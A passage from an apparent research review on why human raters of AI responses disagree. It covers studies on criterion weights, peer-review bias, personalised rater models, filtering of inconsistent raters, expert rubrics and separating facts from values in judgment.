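The halo effect can make a disagreement that comes entirely from weights look as if it comes entirely from perception. In the first row of the table, Mara and Tom perceive both responses identically and differ only in their weights. Now suppose each forms an overall impression first and lets it determine every criterion score. Mara scores A 1.2 points above B on both attributes, and Tom scores it 1.2 points below. Their margins now differ by 2.4 on each attribute, so perception appears to account for the whole gap. The margins average zero, so weights appear to account for none of it.

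The raters' weights also can't be estimated, because the two criterion scores are identical. A milder halo effect would shift the result in the same direction but be harder to notice. Given what Hosking and colleagues found, the split is more believable for formatting than for accuracy.

### Conference reviewers and their own scores

Academic peer review is a large source of criterion scores. Kitch and Shah analysed 75,859 reviews of 19,494 papers submitted to the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a major machine-learning conference. Reviewers scored each paper from 1 to 4 for soundness, presentation and contribution, and gave it an overall rating of 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10.

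Kitch and Shah fitted their monotone algorithm to all the reviews together to find how reviewers as a group turned the three criterion scores into a rating. The contribution score accounted for 47% of the three scores' predictive power. A weighted sum fitted worse than every alternative they tried. Raising one criterion by a point added about 0.4 to the rating when the other criteria were at 1 or 2, and about 1.2 when they were at 3 or 4.

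Kitch and Shah then compared each reviewer's rating with the rating that the group's function would give for that reviewer's own criterion scores. They call the gap commensuration bias, a term from the philosopher Carole Lee. The median gap was about 0.8 points and the mean 0.9, a little under half a step on the rating scale. The gap was more than 3 points in 1% of reviews.

To see whether gaps of this size matter, Kitch and Shah simulated the conference's decisions by accepting the papers with the highest average ratings, up to the real acceptance rate of 29%. When they replaced every rating with the one implied by the reviewer's criterion scores and chose again, nearly 16% of the decisions changed.

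Two unrelated rankings would disagree on 41% of decisions at this acceptance rate, so 16% is substantial. But the ratings don't have to differ much to produce it. If the average ratings are roughly normally distributed, a correlation of about 0.83 between the original and replacement averages would be enough. So many papers sit near the cut-off that moving one randomly chosen reviewer's rating by a single step would reverse the decision on about 30% of them. Ties probably add to the effect, because an average of four ratings can move only in steps of half a point, while the replacement ratings can take any value and so separate papers that had been tied.

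Kitch and Shah acknowledge that area chairs, who oversee the reviews, make the real decisions and don't follow a strict cut-off. They also accept that a reviewer may have a good reason to depart from the group, such as a strength that none of the three criteria covers.

The gaps may not show different weights at all. Some of them come from the rating scale. If the group's function implies a 5, a reviewer who fully agrees with it still has to enter 4 or 6. If the implied ratings were spread evenly between the steps, rounding alone would produce an average gap of 0.5 points. The criterion scores are coarse too, so a reviewer who gives two papers a 3 for contribution may reasonably think one only just earned it.

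Inconsistency could account for more of the gap. No reviewer rated the same paper twice, so the data can't distinguish a reviewer who always puts more weight on presentation from one who was in a generous mood.

Kitch and Shah's comparison of human and AI reviewers suggests that this is a real concern. Using about 27,900 reviews of each kind for the 2024 conference, they calculated the smallest average squared error that any monotone function of the criterion scores could achieve. It was 1.25 for the human reviewers, 1.14 for Llama 3.1 70B and 0.32 for GPT-4o (both models are now old). A single model wrote all the Llama reviews, so differences between individual reviewers can't explain the error for Llama. That error must come from something else, such as chance or qualities of the papers that the criteria missed, and much of the human error could come from the same sources.

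The halo effect would bias the result in the opposite direction. A reviewer who has already decided to reject a paper may lower its contribution score to match. The criterion scores would then agree with the rating, and the gap would be small even if the reviewer's real priorities were unusual. The replacement ratings would also carry over any unfairness in the criterion scores, because the method takes those scores as given.

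The 16% is therefore best read as an estimate of how much decisions depend on the part of a rating that the reviewer's own criterion scores don't explain. Differences in how reviewers weight the criteria are one possible source of that part. Papers averaged almost four reviews each, so researchers could test this by checking whether reviewers of the same paper agree more closely on the replacement ratings than on the originals, after allowing for rounding. If they don't, aligning the reviewers' weights would do little to reduce their disagreement.

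## Does knowing raters' criteria help predict their ratings?

If raters have different criteria and each applies their own consistently, a model given one rater's criteria should predict that rater's choices better than a model that treats them as an average rater. Researchers have found clear gains in prediction when they infer a person's criteria from dozens of past ratings. The gains have usually been tiny when they have only a few ratings or rely on what people say they value in a response.

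### Modelling a crowd, a group or a person

A pluralistic rater model can predict how raters' judgments will split, for example that 60% will choose Response A and 40% Response B. *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) points out that training such a model requires many raters to judge the same items, and that the model can't predict which raters will choose Response B.

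Other models group raters by demographics or similar past ratings and predict a separate answer for each group. They show which groups disagree, but they can stereotype people if they ignore differences within a group.

An individual model predicts how each person will rate an item. Raters don't all have to judge the same items, and a developer can add up the predictions to estimate how any population would split. The difficulty is deciding how to describe each rater to the model, which could receive their age and country, their past ratings, or an account of what they value.

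### Turning past ratings into a profile

Sorensen and colleagues tested "value profiles", which are descriptions of raters written by a language model. Gemini 1.5 Pro reads some of a rater's past ratings and lists the values and beliefs that might explain them. Its instructions include "It is okay to be speculative as long as you are exhaustive". A smaller model, Gemma 2, then reads the profile and a new item, and predicts the probability of each possible rating.

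The researchers trained only the second model. Training the first as well might have taught it to write profiles that predicted ratings well but made no sense to people. They trained the second model on half of the raters and tested it on the other half, so the test profiles described people who were not in its training data.

To compare ways of describing a rater, they calculated the average loss, −log P, where P is the probability the model gave to the rating the person actually chose. The value of a description is how much it reduces that loss:

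usable information = average loss without the description − average loss with it

On OpinionQA, a collection of answers to US survey questions, the model's loss was 0.987 with no information about the person, 0.870 with a profile and 0.829 with up to 32 of the person's past answers. The profile therefore provided 0.117 units of usable information and the past answers 0.158, so the profile kept 74% of the usable information from the past answers. The typical probability that the model assigned to the person's real answer rose from 37% to 42% with the profile and to 44% with the past answers.

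The table shows how accurate the predictions were on three of the four large datasets. In the second, people judged whether comments were hate speech, and in the third, DICES, they judged whether chatbot conversations were toxic.

| Dataset | Ratings per rater | Nothing known about the rater | Demographics | Profile | Past ratings | Information kept by the profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpinionQA | 73 | 52.0% | 61.0% | 60.3% | 62.3% | 74% |
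| Hate speech | 43 | 70.5% | 70.7% | 74.8% | 76.3% | 76% |
| DICES | about 400 | 71.8% | 71.6% | 75.7% | 77.0% | 71% |

Profiles also kept more than 70% on the fourth, ValuePrism. But these are percentages of the improvement in prediction from past ratings, which reduced the loss by only 14% to 16%. Profiles reduced it by 11% or 12%. Most of the uncertainty remained, either because raters were inconsistent or because the model could not infer what mattered to them.

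A profile also provided surprisingly little information, equivalent to eight past answers on OpinionQA and between four and eight ratings on the other two datasets. Yet Gemini had usually read many more than that before writing it. For DICES it read about 200 ratings per person on average, while the model that worked from past ratings saw at most 16, so the 71% probably makes the profiles look better than they are.

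### When a few profiles are enough

Sorensen and colleagues also tested whether a few profiles could replace everyone's individual profiles. They picked 100 profiles at random, calculated how well each one predicted every rater's known ratings, and searched for the set of two, four or eight that predicted best when each rater was assigned to one profile in the set.

Two profiles kept 60% of the usable information on DICES and a little over half on OpinionQA. The OpinionQA groups largely matched liberals and conservatives, although the algorithm had no demographic data. The DICES groups cut across demographics. One profile described a high tolerance for offensive language, and the other described sensitivity to harm. In the hate speech data, where disagreements were more varied, even eight profiles kept only 46%.

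Eight shared profiles did better than personal ones on DICES, keeping 93% of the information compared with 71%. The algorithm had checked the shared profiles against each rater's ratings, while the personal profiles were untested guesses. The second model also had only eight texts to learn, so it could have learned how each group behaved regardless of its profile's content. Either way, the profile that best predicts Tom's ratings may describe someone else, so a developer shouldn't treat it as an account of his reasons.

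The researchers checked whether the second model used the profiles sensibly. They picked the pairs of profiles that produced the most different predictions for an item, then asked Gemini which profile went with which prediction. It was right 80% to 96% of the time, depending on the dataset. For example, it matched a profile emphasising individual liberty with approval of refusing a vaccine. This shows that the second model used the profiles sensibly, at least in these easy cases, but not that the profiles described the raters accurately.

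### Inferred values and stated ones

Sorensen and colleagues did not ask the raters whether their profiles were accurate. They acknowledge that several sets of values could explain the same ratings, and suggest that people could write their own profiles or edit the inferred ones.

In ValuePrism, each "rater" is a value, right or duty rather than a person, and each judgment is about whether an action is moral from that point of view. The name of the value is therefore a correct description of the rater by definition. This makes ValuePrism a useful check on whether a model can apply a given value to new situations, but it can't show how well people's own statements would predict their ratings, because nobody had to describe themselves.

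OpinionQA offers a better comparison because its demographic data include self-reported political ideology. That answer provided 0.091 units of usable information, more than four past answers did (0.081) but less than eight did (0.117). Demographic facts such as sex, race and education added almost nothing, so "demographics" helped on this dataset mostly because they included people's stated views.

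The same did not happen with AI responses. PRISM's demographic data included raters' stated priorities and their written descriptions of themselves and of a good AI, but all of this together did not significantly improve the predictions. However, Sorensen and colleagues had only about six comparisons per rater from PRISM, and they warn that the results are noisy.

### A prediction contest in PRISM

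Chen and colleagues tested many more kinds of personal information on the PRISM data. They started with a pooled model that predicted scores from each response's text features, AI model and screen position, using the same weights for every rater. Among raters with at least four conversations, this model correctly predicted which of two responses the rater had scored higher in 65.8% of pairs. They then added one kind of information about the rater at a time.

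| Change to the pooled model | Change in accuracy (percentage points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Rater's comments on length and layout in other conversations | +0.13 | 0.02 to 0.24 |
| Rater's taste for particular AI models | +0.13 | −0.04 to 0.30 |
| Rater's written wishes for an AI | +0.06 | −0.01 to 0.13 |
| Stated priorities, linked to how others perceived each AI model | +0.02 | −0.11 to 0.17 |
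| Personal weights learned from other conversations | −0.02 | −0.18 to 0.14 |
| Reasons given in other conversations | −0.17 | −0.40 to 0.07 |
| Stated priorities, linked to text features | −0.23 | −0.45 to 0.00 |
| Demographics and experience with AI | −0.55 | −0.85 to −0.26 |
| A better pooled model, with no personal information | +1.11 | 0.73 to 1.52 |

A gain of 0.13 percentage points means one more correct prediction in about 770 pairs. Comments on length and layout are the only personal information for which the gain's interval lies entirely above zero, and even that result might not hold after a correction for the number of comparisons. The rules for detecting these comments miss most of them, so a better detector might increase the gain.

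The better pooled model used decision trees and was trained directly on pairs of responses. It predicted one more pair correctly in about every 90, without using any information about the individual rater. Adding raters' stated priorities didn't help either.

Personal information about raters can make predictions worse. The model has to estimate a weight for each added piece of information, and the errors in those estimates can outweigh the benefit if the information only weakly predicts their ratings.

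### Real differences that are hard to measure

Although the gains were small, Chen and colleagues found stable differences between raters in the weights they give to five of the twelve text features. The differences were largest for length. On a standardised scale, the average weight on length was 0.23, with a standard deviation of 0.17 between raters. If the weights follow a normal distribution, about 9% of raters prefer shorter responses, other things being equal. This evidence depends mainly on one statistical model, because a method with fewer assumptions was too imprecise to confirm that raters differ in the weight they put on length.

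It is much easier to show that people differ than to find out how a particular person differs. PRISM raters scored about 21 opening responses each, and the weight a person put on length varied as much between conversations as it did between people. This helps explain why weights estimated from one half of a rater's conversations had an average correlation of only 0.02 with weights estimated from the other half. The correlation was no higher than 0.13 even in simulations that doubled the stable differences between people.

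Even a perfect estimate of a rater's personal weights would often leave the predicted choice unchanged. Suppose the pooled model predicts that Mara will score Response A 5 points above B, but the real gap is 9 points because she likes length more than most people. Knowing how much weight she gives length would improve the predicted scores without changing the predicted winner. Chen and colleagues found that personal weights reduced the squared error of the predicted scores but did not improve the predicted rankings.

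### An AI model trained on one's own ratings

In PRISM-X, Kirk and colleagues tested whether people would prefer an AI model trained on their own ratings. They compared four versions of Llama 3.1:

- The generic version came straight from its developer, Meta.
- The pooled version had further training on everyone's PRISM ratings.
- The personal version had the same ratings but also learned a short numerical code for each rater.
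- The prompted version had no further training, but received a written description of the user. Some users' descriptions contained only demographics, while others also had a summary of their stated preferences and past conversations.

The 530 returning raters talked to all four without knowing which was which.

| Version | Share of first choices after the opening response | Average score compared with the generic version |
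|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.8% | +5.8 |
| Pooled | 28.5% | +4.3 |
| Generic | 22.0% | – |
| Prompted | 17.7% | −3.6 |

Three quarters of the personal version's advantage over the generic one came from training on everyone's ratings. The personal code added only about 1.5 points out of 100. Response length is unlikely to explain that 1.5-point gain, since opening responses from the personal and pooled versions had the same average length. Both versions' opening responses were longer than the generic version's, however.

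Kirk and colleagues suggest that the pooled version may already have been partly personalized. If people who ask about religion tend to want a different kind of answer than people who ask about software do, a model can learn this from the prompts without knowing who is asking. The returning raters may also have asked about the same topics as before.

The written descriptions did less harm than they appear to in the table. Users rated the versions prompted with demographics alone 52 on average, and those that also had a summary 59. The generic version must have averaged about 59 too, so the summary seems to have neither helped nor hurt. Prompted responses were also the shortest, which explains much of their lower ratings. The descriptions might work better with today's far more capable models.

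Raters' inconsistency also limits how accurately any method can predict their ratings. After each set of conversations, raters ranked the four versions and scored them. The version they scored highest was also the one they ranked first only 68.8% of the time.

Kirk and colleagues also had GPT-4o role-play as each rater, using the person's demographics, written values and wishes for an AI. When given the real conversations, it picked the rater's favourite response 40.1% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. But they didn't test it without the personal details, so we can't tell how much of its accuracy came from those details and how much from its general ability to recognise a good answer. It was also more than twice as likely to rank the first response shown as the best as it was the last.

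Despite these results, people found personalisation more acceptable when it was based on stated preferences or explicit ratings (an average of 74 on a scale from 0 to 100) than when it inferred preferences from data such as demographics or chat history (53).

### Learning how a rater explains things

Written explanations contain information that ratings don't, so a model might learn more about a rater from both. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* tested whether language models could imitate individual raters' labels and explanations. It used VariErr, a language-inference dataset, and a second dataset in which four people judged how similar two texts were in meaning.

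A single explanation is weak evidence of who wrote it, because most of its content comes from the item. The researchers turned each explanation into a list of numbers and removed as much of the item's content as they could. A classifier then correctly identified the writer among the four VariErr raters about 57% of the time, compared with 25% by guessing. When the researchers averaged the lists from 50 explanations by the same rater, the classifier was right 96% of the time.

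They then trained a separate copy of a small model, Qwen3, on each rater's labels and explanations. These copies predicted the VariErr labels with 63.8% accuracy. The original model reached 49.2% when given a written profile of the rater, and 47.2% with no information about the rater's history. Profiles may have worked better for Sorensen and colleagues because they trained the model that read the profiles. Larger models also made better use of information in the prompt.

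The researchers then trained each copy to prefer its own rater's explanation over another rater's explanation of the same label. An AI judge matched the copies' VariErr explanations to the right person slightly more often, 32.8% of the time instead of 30.0%, but label accuracy fell slightly, to 62.7%. A model can therefore get better at imitating a rater's explanations without predicting their labels more accurately. Some of what it learns is writing style, such as sentence length and how often the rater uses words like "might".

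The experiments don't show whether explanations help predict labels, because every trained copy learned from both explanations and labels. Comparing these copies with one trained only on labels would test this.

### Can a model work out why people will disagree?

A model with no information about individual raters might still predict a split by generating reasons for each side. In *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025), Ni, Fan and colleagues tested this on five datasets, including HelpSteer2 preferences. They asked models to estimate what share of people would give a particular answer.

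Ni and colleagues compared ordinary chat models with reasoning models from the DeepSeek-R1 family, which had learned to solve problems with checkable answers and are now nearly two years old. On heavily contested items, the reasoning models did better in only 18% of 50 comparisons. The chat models did better with step-by-step thinking than without it in 70% of comparisons. Ni and colleagues also read a sample of the models' reasoning and found that the reasoning models usually assumed everyone would apply the guidelines in the same way, while the chat models considered people's different backgrounds.

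The test on contested items has a weakness, because a model could do well by always predicting an even split. If five people divide three to two, a prediction of 50% is wrong by only 10 percentage points. Answering 50% every time would have beaten all three groups of models on the contested HelpSteer2 items, where the average error without example items was 20 points for chat models that thought step by step, 24 for reasoning models and 27 for chat models that answered directly.

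Contested items are harder to find in a random sample, and the reasoning models were neither clearly better nor clearly worse at this than the chat models. On HelpSteer2, the correlation between predicted and actual disagreement averaged 0.18 for chat models that thought step by step and 0.14 for the other two groups. So although these models could think of reasons why people might disagree, they could rarely tell which items people would disagree about.

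### Why the results differ

The number of ratings per person only partly explains the difference. OpinionQA has 73 answers per person, while PRISM raters had about six conversations each. But just two past answers raised accuracy on OpinionQA by 4 percentage points, far more than the largest gain from any personal information in PRISM.

The task seems to matter more. People's answers to survey questions are often correlated, so one answer about politics can be very useful for predicting another. PRISM raters chose their own topics and compared several answers to the same prompt. Most preferred longer, more relevant responses, so a pooled model could already predict much of what was predictable. The personal differences may have depended on the topic.

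The models also had different inputs. Gemma 2 read the full text of each item, whereas Chen and colleagues' models used twelve measured features, not the text of the responses. A language model that reads both a rater's stated priorities and the responses might predict that rater's choices better, but PRISM has too few ratings per person to test this well.

Inferred criteria also have an advantage over stated ones because they come from the same kind of judgment the model has to predict. A profile inferred from Tom's ratings can reflect a dislike of long answers even if he has never noticed it. His stated criteria can include only what he knows and thinks to mention, although they could help with new kinds of request that his past ratings don't cover.

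Finally, the studies measured different things. Usable information increases whenever a model gives the right answer a higher probability, but accuracy increases only when the model's first choice changes. A model can also please its users more without predicting their rankings better, or imitate their explanations without predicting their labels.

A direct test would have the same people judge at least 100 pairs of AI responses and write down their criteria. A language model would then predict each person's new choices from their own statement, from a profile inferred from their ratings, and, as a control, from another rater's statement.

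## Can stated reasons be used to repair the data?

If Tom chose the short answer about rice because he missed the last line of the long one, a developer can ask him to look again. If he just prefers short answers, looking again won't change his choice, and deleting his vote would misrepresent him. Repair therefore aims to remove error, so that each label records what the rater thinks after reading the responses properly and understanding the question. It also aims to record real disagreement, so that the split in the data matches the split among people.

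These aims can conflict. Suppose 60 of 100 raters choose A and 40 choose B, but 10 of the 40 chose B by mistake and would switch to A if they looked again. The true split is 70/30. A developer applies a filter that removes 8 of the 10 mistaken votes, along with 18 of the 30 sincere votes for B. Mistakes now make up 14% of the votes for B instead of 25%, but the split has moved from 60/40 to 81/19, which is slightly further from the true split. If the 8 mistaken raters had corrected their votes instead, the split would have been 68/32.

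Researchers don't always separate the two aims. *Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment* (2024) lists six sources of unreliable feedback, based on a reading of examples from a public Anthropic dataset. One is that raters have different criteria, such as how much they emphasise helpfulness or harmlessness, but a developer who wants to record disagreement would want to keep that information.

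A developer may also overrule raters who have made no mistake. Movva and colleagues found that users of Chatbot Arena tended to vote against refusals, often in favour of toxic responses. Relabelling the harmful examples improved safety by 37% without reducing general performance. That improvement may justify the relabelling, but the new labels no longer record what the users preferred.

### Matching remedies to causes

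Each of the five causes of disagreement calls for a different remedy, and researchers have tested some of these remedies much more than others.

| Cause | Remedy | What researchers have tried | What is still a proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| A slip | Point out what the rater missed and ask again | VariErr's raters withdrew some of their own labels in a language task | Rechecking preferences, with a comparison group that sees no reasons |
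| An unclear prompt | Add the missing context and collect new judgments | Counting unclear prompts among contested pairs | Measuring how much disagreement remains after the change |
| Different perceptions | Define the attribute with examples, or have an expert score it | Lv and colleagues trained raters on shared definitions | Measuring whether definitions bring criterion scores closer together |
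| Different weights | Model raters or groups separately | Personal weights improved Movva and colleagues' predictions, but gains in PRISM were tiny | Using weights that raters of AI responses have revised themselves |
| Inconsistency | Repeat the item, then average the answers or give them less weight | Ghafouri and colleagues measured how filtering changes harm labels | Testing whether filtering improves a reward model |

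Reasons are most useful for choosing which row applies. If a rater makes a false claim about a response, the first row applies, and if the rater complains about its length, the fourth probably does. Reasons are less useful for inconsistency, because a rater can give equally convincing reasons for opposite choices on different days.

### Answers without a settled preference

Ghafouri and colleagues propose four tests for finding answers that don't reflect a settled preference. A rater judges the same item again later, judges an equivalent item in different words, sees the same two responses in the opposite order, and judges several items that involve the same value. Someone with a settled preference should answer consistently. However, a rater who scores everything 100 would also answer consistently, so passing the tests doesn't prove that a preference is real.

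They used the first test to interpret the 44 cases in PRISM where a rater gave the same response two very different scores. They sorted these cases into four types and proposed a remedy for each.

| What lies behind the answer | Share of the 44 cases | Proposed remedy |
|---|---|---|
| No real attitude | 57% | Exclude the answer or give it less weight |
| A preference formed on the spot | 32% | Ask in a better way and interpret the answer with caution |
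| A fault in the measurement, such as a rater who didn't read the response | 9% | Fix the form or screen the raters |
| A genuine but unsettled preference | 2% | Train on it, and model different raters separately |

In the clearest example of the first type, a rater scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" on three occasions and gave it 10, 50 and 100. In an example of the second, a rater gave 87 and 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. The answer could seem balanced or evasive, depending on what the rater had in mind at the time.

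The percentages depend heavily on the researchers' judgment. They classified a case partly by whether anyone could plausibly hold a stable preference about that kind of content, so it is unsurprising that all 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and similar exchanges fell into the first type. PRISM raters also scored opening responses alongside others, so the same greeting might have been the best on the screen one day and the worst on another. A short comment such as "friendlier than the rest" would have shown that the rater was comparing responses.

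The second test used PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people scored how harmful various prompts were, from 0 to 100. For three pairs of prompts that the researchers considered equivalent, 16.7% of the paired scores differed by more than 30 points. One rater gave 100 to a request for ways to override a reactor's safety systems and 0 to a similar request in different technical language.

None of these tests would detect a rater who always takes "helpful" to mean emotionally supportive, because that rater would be consistent. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend interviews for finding such differences. Written reasons could reveal some of them more cheaply, since a rater who keeps praising warmth gives a good clue to what they mean by "helpful".

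Repeats are cheap for a large project. In Ghafouri and colleagues' example, five raters judge 2,000 items each at 50 cents an item, and repeating 5% of the items adds $250 to a budget of $5,000. They advise at least 15 to 20 repeats per person, which at a 5% repeat rate requires each person to judge 300 to 400 items. PRISM raters scored only about 21 opening responses each, so repeating 15 of them would have added about 70% to that part of the work. Even 20 repeats give only a rough estimate, because a rater who agrees with themselves 80% of the time in the long run could easily score from 65% to 95%.

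### Which raters would a filter remove?

To see how inconsistent raters affect the data, Ghafouri and colleagues needed a measure that did not depend on repeated items. They grouped the PluriHarms prompts into themes, such as privacy or self-harm, and calculated

inconsistency = variance of a rater's scores within a theme / average variance of that rater's scores in random sets of prompts

A value near 1 means that a rater's scores vary as much within a theme as they do across unrelated prompts. The researchers take this as a sign of weak or absent preferences, but it could also result from careful reading. If Mara gives 90 to every prompt about self-harm and 20 to every prompt about privacy, her inconsistency is 0. If Tom gives 90 to dangerous prompts and 20 to harmless ones, and every theme contains equal numbers of both, his inconsistency is about 1, even if he would give the same scores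 next month.

The researchers themselves expect raters to make distinctions within a theme. In their test of wording, they say a question about self-injury should get a lower harm score if the user explains that they want to avoid the risks. A rater who follows this principle will give more varied scores within the theme, and so may look less consistent.

The less consistent half of the raters gave harm scores 13.2 points lower on average, and the correlation between inconsistency and harm scores was −0.65. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency biases the data towards permissive judgments. But the inconsistency measure could produce part of this pattern. A strict rater who scores nearly every prompt in a theme close to 90 will vary little, while a permissive rater who saves high scores for the worst prompts will vary more.

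They then simulated panels of five raters and counted how often the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful would change. Their headline result is that filtering out the less consistent raters flips the verdict for 18.6% of prompts. In their appendix, 17 prompts flipped when the panels came only from the more consistent half, and 11 when they came only from the less consistent half. PluriHarms has 150 prompts, so 18.6% seems to be the total for both comparisons, and filtering alone would flip about 11%. Similarly, the 13.2 points are the gap between the two halves, so removing the less consistent half would raise the overall average by only half as much.

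Even 11% is a large effect for a safety dataset, but the flips don't show which verdicts are right. Removing half of the raters at random would be a useful comparison, since some prompts are so close to the threshold that almost any change of panel would flip their verdicts.

Filtering is much more likely to remove a point of view than a particular demographic group. Among 97 raters, characteristics such as age, race, education and politics explained almost none of the differences in inconsistency, although the sample was too small to rule out modest effects. Removing permissive raters improves the data if they are careless, but if they have thought about it and consider fewer things harmful, it removes a considered opinion, and a check of demographic balance would not reveal the loss.

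Filtering out inconsistent raters can also remove people who are careful but uncertain, even if the developer measures inconsistency properly with repeated items. Suppose half of the raters always choose A, while the other half see good arguments on both sides and choose A half the time. The data show a 75/25 split. If the developer removes everyone who changes their mind, the split becomes 100/0, and the reward model is trained as if the choice were easy.

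It would be safer to give less weight to particular judgments than to remove raters, and to ask raters for their reasons before doing either. A rater who praises a response as balanced in May and criticises it as evasive in June may be torn between two fair descriptions. The developer should keep that uncertainty in the data. If one of the reasons describes something that isn't in the response, the rater is more likely to have made a mistake.

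### Collecting reasons along with choices

Developers can use reasons to repair data only if raters record them. Lv and colleagues asked 16 experts to compare research reports and required them to write one to three sentences on the main reason for each choice. Their example of a reason is that one report covers two more of the requested sub-questions and the other contradicts itself on the timeline. A reason like this is easy to check. Bansal and colleagues' examples suggest that comparing responses prompts raters to name a difference between them.

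Lv and colleagues used these reasons only for auditing and quality control. Their main product was a model that writes a rubric, a weighted list of criteria, for each new research question. During training, the model proposes a rubric, and an AI judge scores both reports on every criterion. The model earns a point if the weighted average is higher for the report that most experts preferred, and loses a point otherwise. An AI judge also awards it points for well-constructed rubrics. The criteria therefore come from the experts' choices and what the model already knew, rather than from the experts' written reasons.

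On new pairs of reports, the learned rubrics matched the experts' preference 65.7% of the time, compared with 58.5% for rubrics from the same model before this training and 48.8% for a general rubric written by people. Lv and colleagues argue that the learned rubrics are close to the practical limit because two experts agreed only 71.4% of the time. But that limit depends on how disagreement is spread across the pairs. If the experts all agreed on 43% of the pairs and guessed on the rest, no model could match the majority more than about 71% of the time. If instead each expert had an 83% chance of picking the better report in every pair, they would agree just as often, but a model that always picked the better report would match the majority of three experts about 92% of the time.

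The experts' unused reasons could help distinguish these cases. If experts on both sides of a split give vague reasons, they may have been guessing. If those on one side consistently mention depth and those on the other mention clarity, they probably have different priorities. Researchers could also check whether the learned rubrics contain the criteria that experts named.

Some of the quality controls would hide disagreement before it reached the data. Raters had to agree with the researchers on at least 80% of 20 practice pairs before they could start, and those who later fell below 80% on similar pairs had to stop and retrain. A rater with unusual taste could fail the practice round for the same reason as a careless one, although Lv and colleagues say the round was meant to align interpretations of the criteria, not to enforce a single taste. The instructions also told raters to put relevance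 to the question first when the criteria conflicted, so a rater who mentions relevance may just be following instructions.

Zhang and colleagues' Community Alignment dataset is better suited to studying disagreement. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can compare the explanations of raters who chose different responses to the same prompt. The typical rater also made 67 comparisons, so researchers can look for reasons that the same person gives repeatedly. The project team audited the explanations for quality. Zhang and colleagues suggest that explanations of single comparisons could also help with training, but they did not test this on their own data. They cite 2024 work by Just and colleagues that adds explanations to a method for training language models directly on preferences.

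Stated reasons also can't fully repair data after collection, because raters can't choose a response they never see. When Zhang and colleagues sampled four responses in the usual way, only 15% of sets, averaged across models, included a response that reflected traditional values. When they asked a model to write four responses representing diverse values, the figure rose to 60%. If no response in a set reflects traditional values, a rater who holds those values might choose the least unsuitable one and give an honest reason for it, but the data wouldn't show what that rater wanted.

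### Expert rubrics against plain comparisons

If raters have criteria, one option is to have them score each criterion and calculate the overall judgment from the scores. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this approach against plain comparisons. They had 51 practising lawyers evaluate AI answers to 30 realistic legal tasks. For each task, a lawyer either scored three answers with a rubric that legal experts had written for that task, or compared the answers in pairs without a rubric.

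To provide a check on the results, Yang and colleagues instructed Claude Opus 4.6 to write excellent, good and intermediate answers. The instructions covered six aspects, including precision, completeness and nuance.

| | Plain comparisons | Expert rubrics |
|---|---|---|
| How often the answer of higher intended quality won | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Average correlation between the intended ranking and the lawyers' combined ranking | 0.91 | 0.15 |
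| Median time per evaluation | 1.92 minutes | 4.73 minutes |

The correlations make the difference look larger because they combine many judgments. There were about 17 comparisons for each task and pair of quality levels. If the judgments were independent, a majority of 17 would be right about 93% of the time with each judgment 66.9% accurate, but only about 64% of the time with each 54.2% accurate.

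Length may account for most of the advantage. Better answers tended to be longer, so Yang and colleagues collected another 300 comparisons after reversing which answer was longer. They estimate that about 66% of the comparisons' advantage over chance was associated with length. Without that share, the better answer would have won about 56% of the time, close to the figure for rubrics. The estimate assumes that being longer helps an excellent answer as much as being shorter hurts it. Length can also be part of quality in legal work, where a good answer may need to cover unusual cases.

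The rubrics may also have been a poor match for the task. In about three quarters of the comparisons on individual criteria, answers of different quality received the same score. A checklist can show that an answer mentions a deadline without showing how well it reasons about the consequences. It is hard to tell whether using criteria is a problem in general, because the lawyers with rubrics also scored answers one at a time, while the others saw two side by side. A third group that compared answers side by side using the rubric would separate these effects.

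Most importantly, the lawyers were applying someone else's criteria. The experiment is a reason for caution about replacing a rater's overall choice with a sum of criterion scores, but it provides little evidence about reasons that raters give in their own words. Yang and colleagues also point out that rubrics can show why one answer is better, which a choice alone cannot. A developer could get some of the benefits of both by asking raters to compare the answers first and then give a short reason. That order would also keep a list of criteria from influencing the choice.

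### Separating facts from values in Denver

In a 1976 article in *Science*, Kenneth Hammond and Leonard Adelman described an early attempt to settle a public dispute with captured weights. The Denver police wanted to replace their standard handgun ammunition with hollow-point bullets, and critics feared the new bullets would cause worse injuries. Both sides argued about which bullet was best, mixing the technical question of what each bullet does with the moral question of which effects matter most.

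Hammond and Adelman gave the two questions to different people. City officials and members of the public judged hypothetical bullets that differed in stopping power, severity of injury and threat to bystanders. Their judgments revealed how much weight they gave to each quality. Experts in ballistics and medicine then rated real bullets on the same qualities, without saying which bullet the city should use. The researchers combined the two sets of judgments:

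overall score = Σ (weight from the public and officials) × (rating from the experts)

The council accepted a bullet that scored well. Neither side had to persuade the other to change its values, and the experts no longer decided how much an injury mattered.

The same division of labour could work for the answers about rice. A food scientist would score their accuracy and safety, while Mara and Tom would supply the weights for safety, detail and brevity. If Mara and Tom still disagreed, the cause could not be a difference in how they perceived accuracy. Kitch and Shah's correction of peer-review scores does roughly the reverse, keeping each reviewer's criterion scores but replacing the reviewer's weights with the group's.

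However, many attributes of AI responses have no neutral expert to judge them. The three psychiatrists in Jafari and colleagues' study, for example, disagreed about what a good statement of limits required. A developer would first have to separate what such a statement contains from how much each part matters. The equation also assumes that strengths can make up for weaknesses, and people may not accept that when the weakness is in safety.

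### Letting raters revise their own weights

Another option is to show raters what their judgments imply and let them object. Length accounted for more than half of Mara's captured weight, although she had said it hardly mattered. If she saw this, she might admit she likes long answers or say that length should not count.

Her answer could change the label. Suppose one response has 50 more words than another but one fewer correct claim, and both contain the same number of warnings. Mara's equation puts the longer response 8.5 points ahead, because length adds 11 points and the missing claim subtracts 2.5. If the researcher sets the weight on length to zero at her request, the shorter response leads by 2.5 points. This replaces a label that reflects how she judges in practice with one that reflects the standard she endorses. It might be best to store both, because a developer who wants to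 predict what users will like needs the old label, while one who wants to follow users' considered standards may prefer the new one.

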